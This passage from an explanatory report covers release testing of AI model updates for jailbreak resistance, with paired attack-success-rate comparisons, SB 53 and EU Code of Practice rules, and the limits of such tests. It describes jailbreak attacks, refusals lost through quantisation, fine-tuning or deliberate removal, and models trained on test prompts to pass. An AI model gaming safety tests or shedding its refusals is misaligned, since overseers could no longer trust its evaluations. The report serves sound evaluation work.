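| Full precision, customer-service prompt | 22 | 17 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Full precision, tutor prompt | 16 | 18 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless instructions | 27 | 20 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 4-bit copy | 48 | 19 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

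The average rise is 0.9 points. Even if the errors in the five rows were perfectly correlated, the upper limit on the average rise would be just under 2.0, so B passes on average. The company can release B at full precision. The 4-bit copy fails, so the company has to hold it back, choose another format and test that from the beginning.

When every variant must pass, a good version is more likely to fail by chance, though a weak version is no more likely to get through. A good version with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass all ten only about 35% of the time. A team that adds variants should therefore add prompts too, so that each result depends less on chance.

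The margin limits only how much the attack success rate (ASR) can rise from one version to the next. If the reference version has an ASR of 40%, a new version with 41% would pass, so each type of harm also needs an absolute ceiling. The company cannot derive the ceiling or the margin from statistics, because both depend on how much harm it is willing to risk.

### Whether the rules require a retest after a small update

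California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, but an updated model needs one only if it has been "substantially modified". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning by its developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

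The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how the developer decides when a modification is large enough to report. A developer therefore has to report a small change only if the change meets the developer's own criteria. The California Legislature also required large developers to follow their frameworks, so a developer that promised to retest every new build would have to do so.

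The law's subject, catastrophic risk, is also narrower than jailbreak resistance. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Help with a biological weapon qualifies, but an update that made a model much more willing to write fraudulent emails probably would not.

A developer may use a system card as its transparency report. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1, even though it was numbered as a minor update. It is unclear whether changing only a classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in August 2026, counts as modifying a "frontier model", because the law defines that term by the computing power used to train the model itself.

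The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, companies that sign agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose and justify these points themselves, based on measures such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or user access. They must carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and again when the conditions in Measure 7.6 of the Code are met. They need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate".

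A company could therefore write trigger points that cover every new build, but these provisions do not require it to. Like SB 53, the Code leaves much of the decision to the developer, although it at least calls for some testing between major releases.

An exemption in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice could reduce testing of small updates. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies need not publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can also skip independent external evaluation of a similarly safe model, and they show that it is similar using benchmark scores and features such as architecture.

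A lightly fine-tuned or compressed version would easily meet those conditions, because it keeps the original's architecture and usually most of its benchmark scores, including in many of the cases where refusal fell sharply. A paired test of refusal under attack would be a better basis for the exemption.

### What a release test can miss

A pass applies only to the attacks the team ran. For example, adaptive tree search alone would have missed Fable 5.1's larger rise in ASR under persuasion. Using several unrelated attacks lowers this risk but can't cover attacks that don't exist yet. The team should add new jailbreaks to the prompt set as people report them, and rerun the reference on the enlarged set.

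A prompt set also becomes less reliable with repeated testing. If a team keeps adjusting a model until it passes, some passes will be due to luck. If each attempt had a 5% chance of being wrongly approved, ten independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false approval. Training on the test prompts, or on close copies of them, would be worse, because the model could learn to refuse those prompts and little else. The team can use one set during development and keep another for the final decision, but the second set also becomes less reliable each time the model fails and the team retrains it.

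Because these tests are expensive, developers will be tempted to skip steps for updates that look minor. A reasonable compromise is to run the paired comparison on every build, and to reserve the repeated training runs and the full adaptive attacks for changes to the weights or to how the model processes input. The drawback is that a new system prompt or classifier could create a weakness that only an adaptive attack would find.

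Anyone can compress or fine-tune an open model after release, and the developer cannot test the versions they make. Testing before release therefore cannot guarantee that a model will keep refusing after someone tries to remove its refusals. All 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested lost much of their resistance under at least one deliberate method of removing it.

Accidental damage is easier to limit. The developer can test the most popular 4-bit formats and a few common kinds of harmless fine-tuning, then publish the prompts, the judge model's instructions and the reference version's results. People who make their own copies could then run the same paired comparison. Publishing the prompts also makes it easier to train on them, so the developer would still need a separate, private set for its own decisions.
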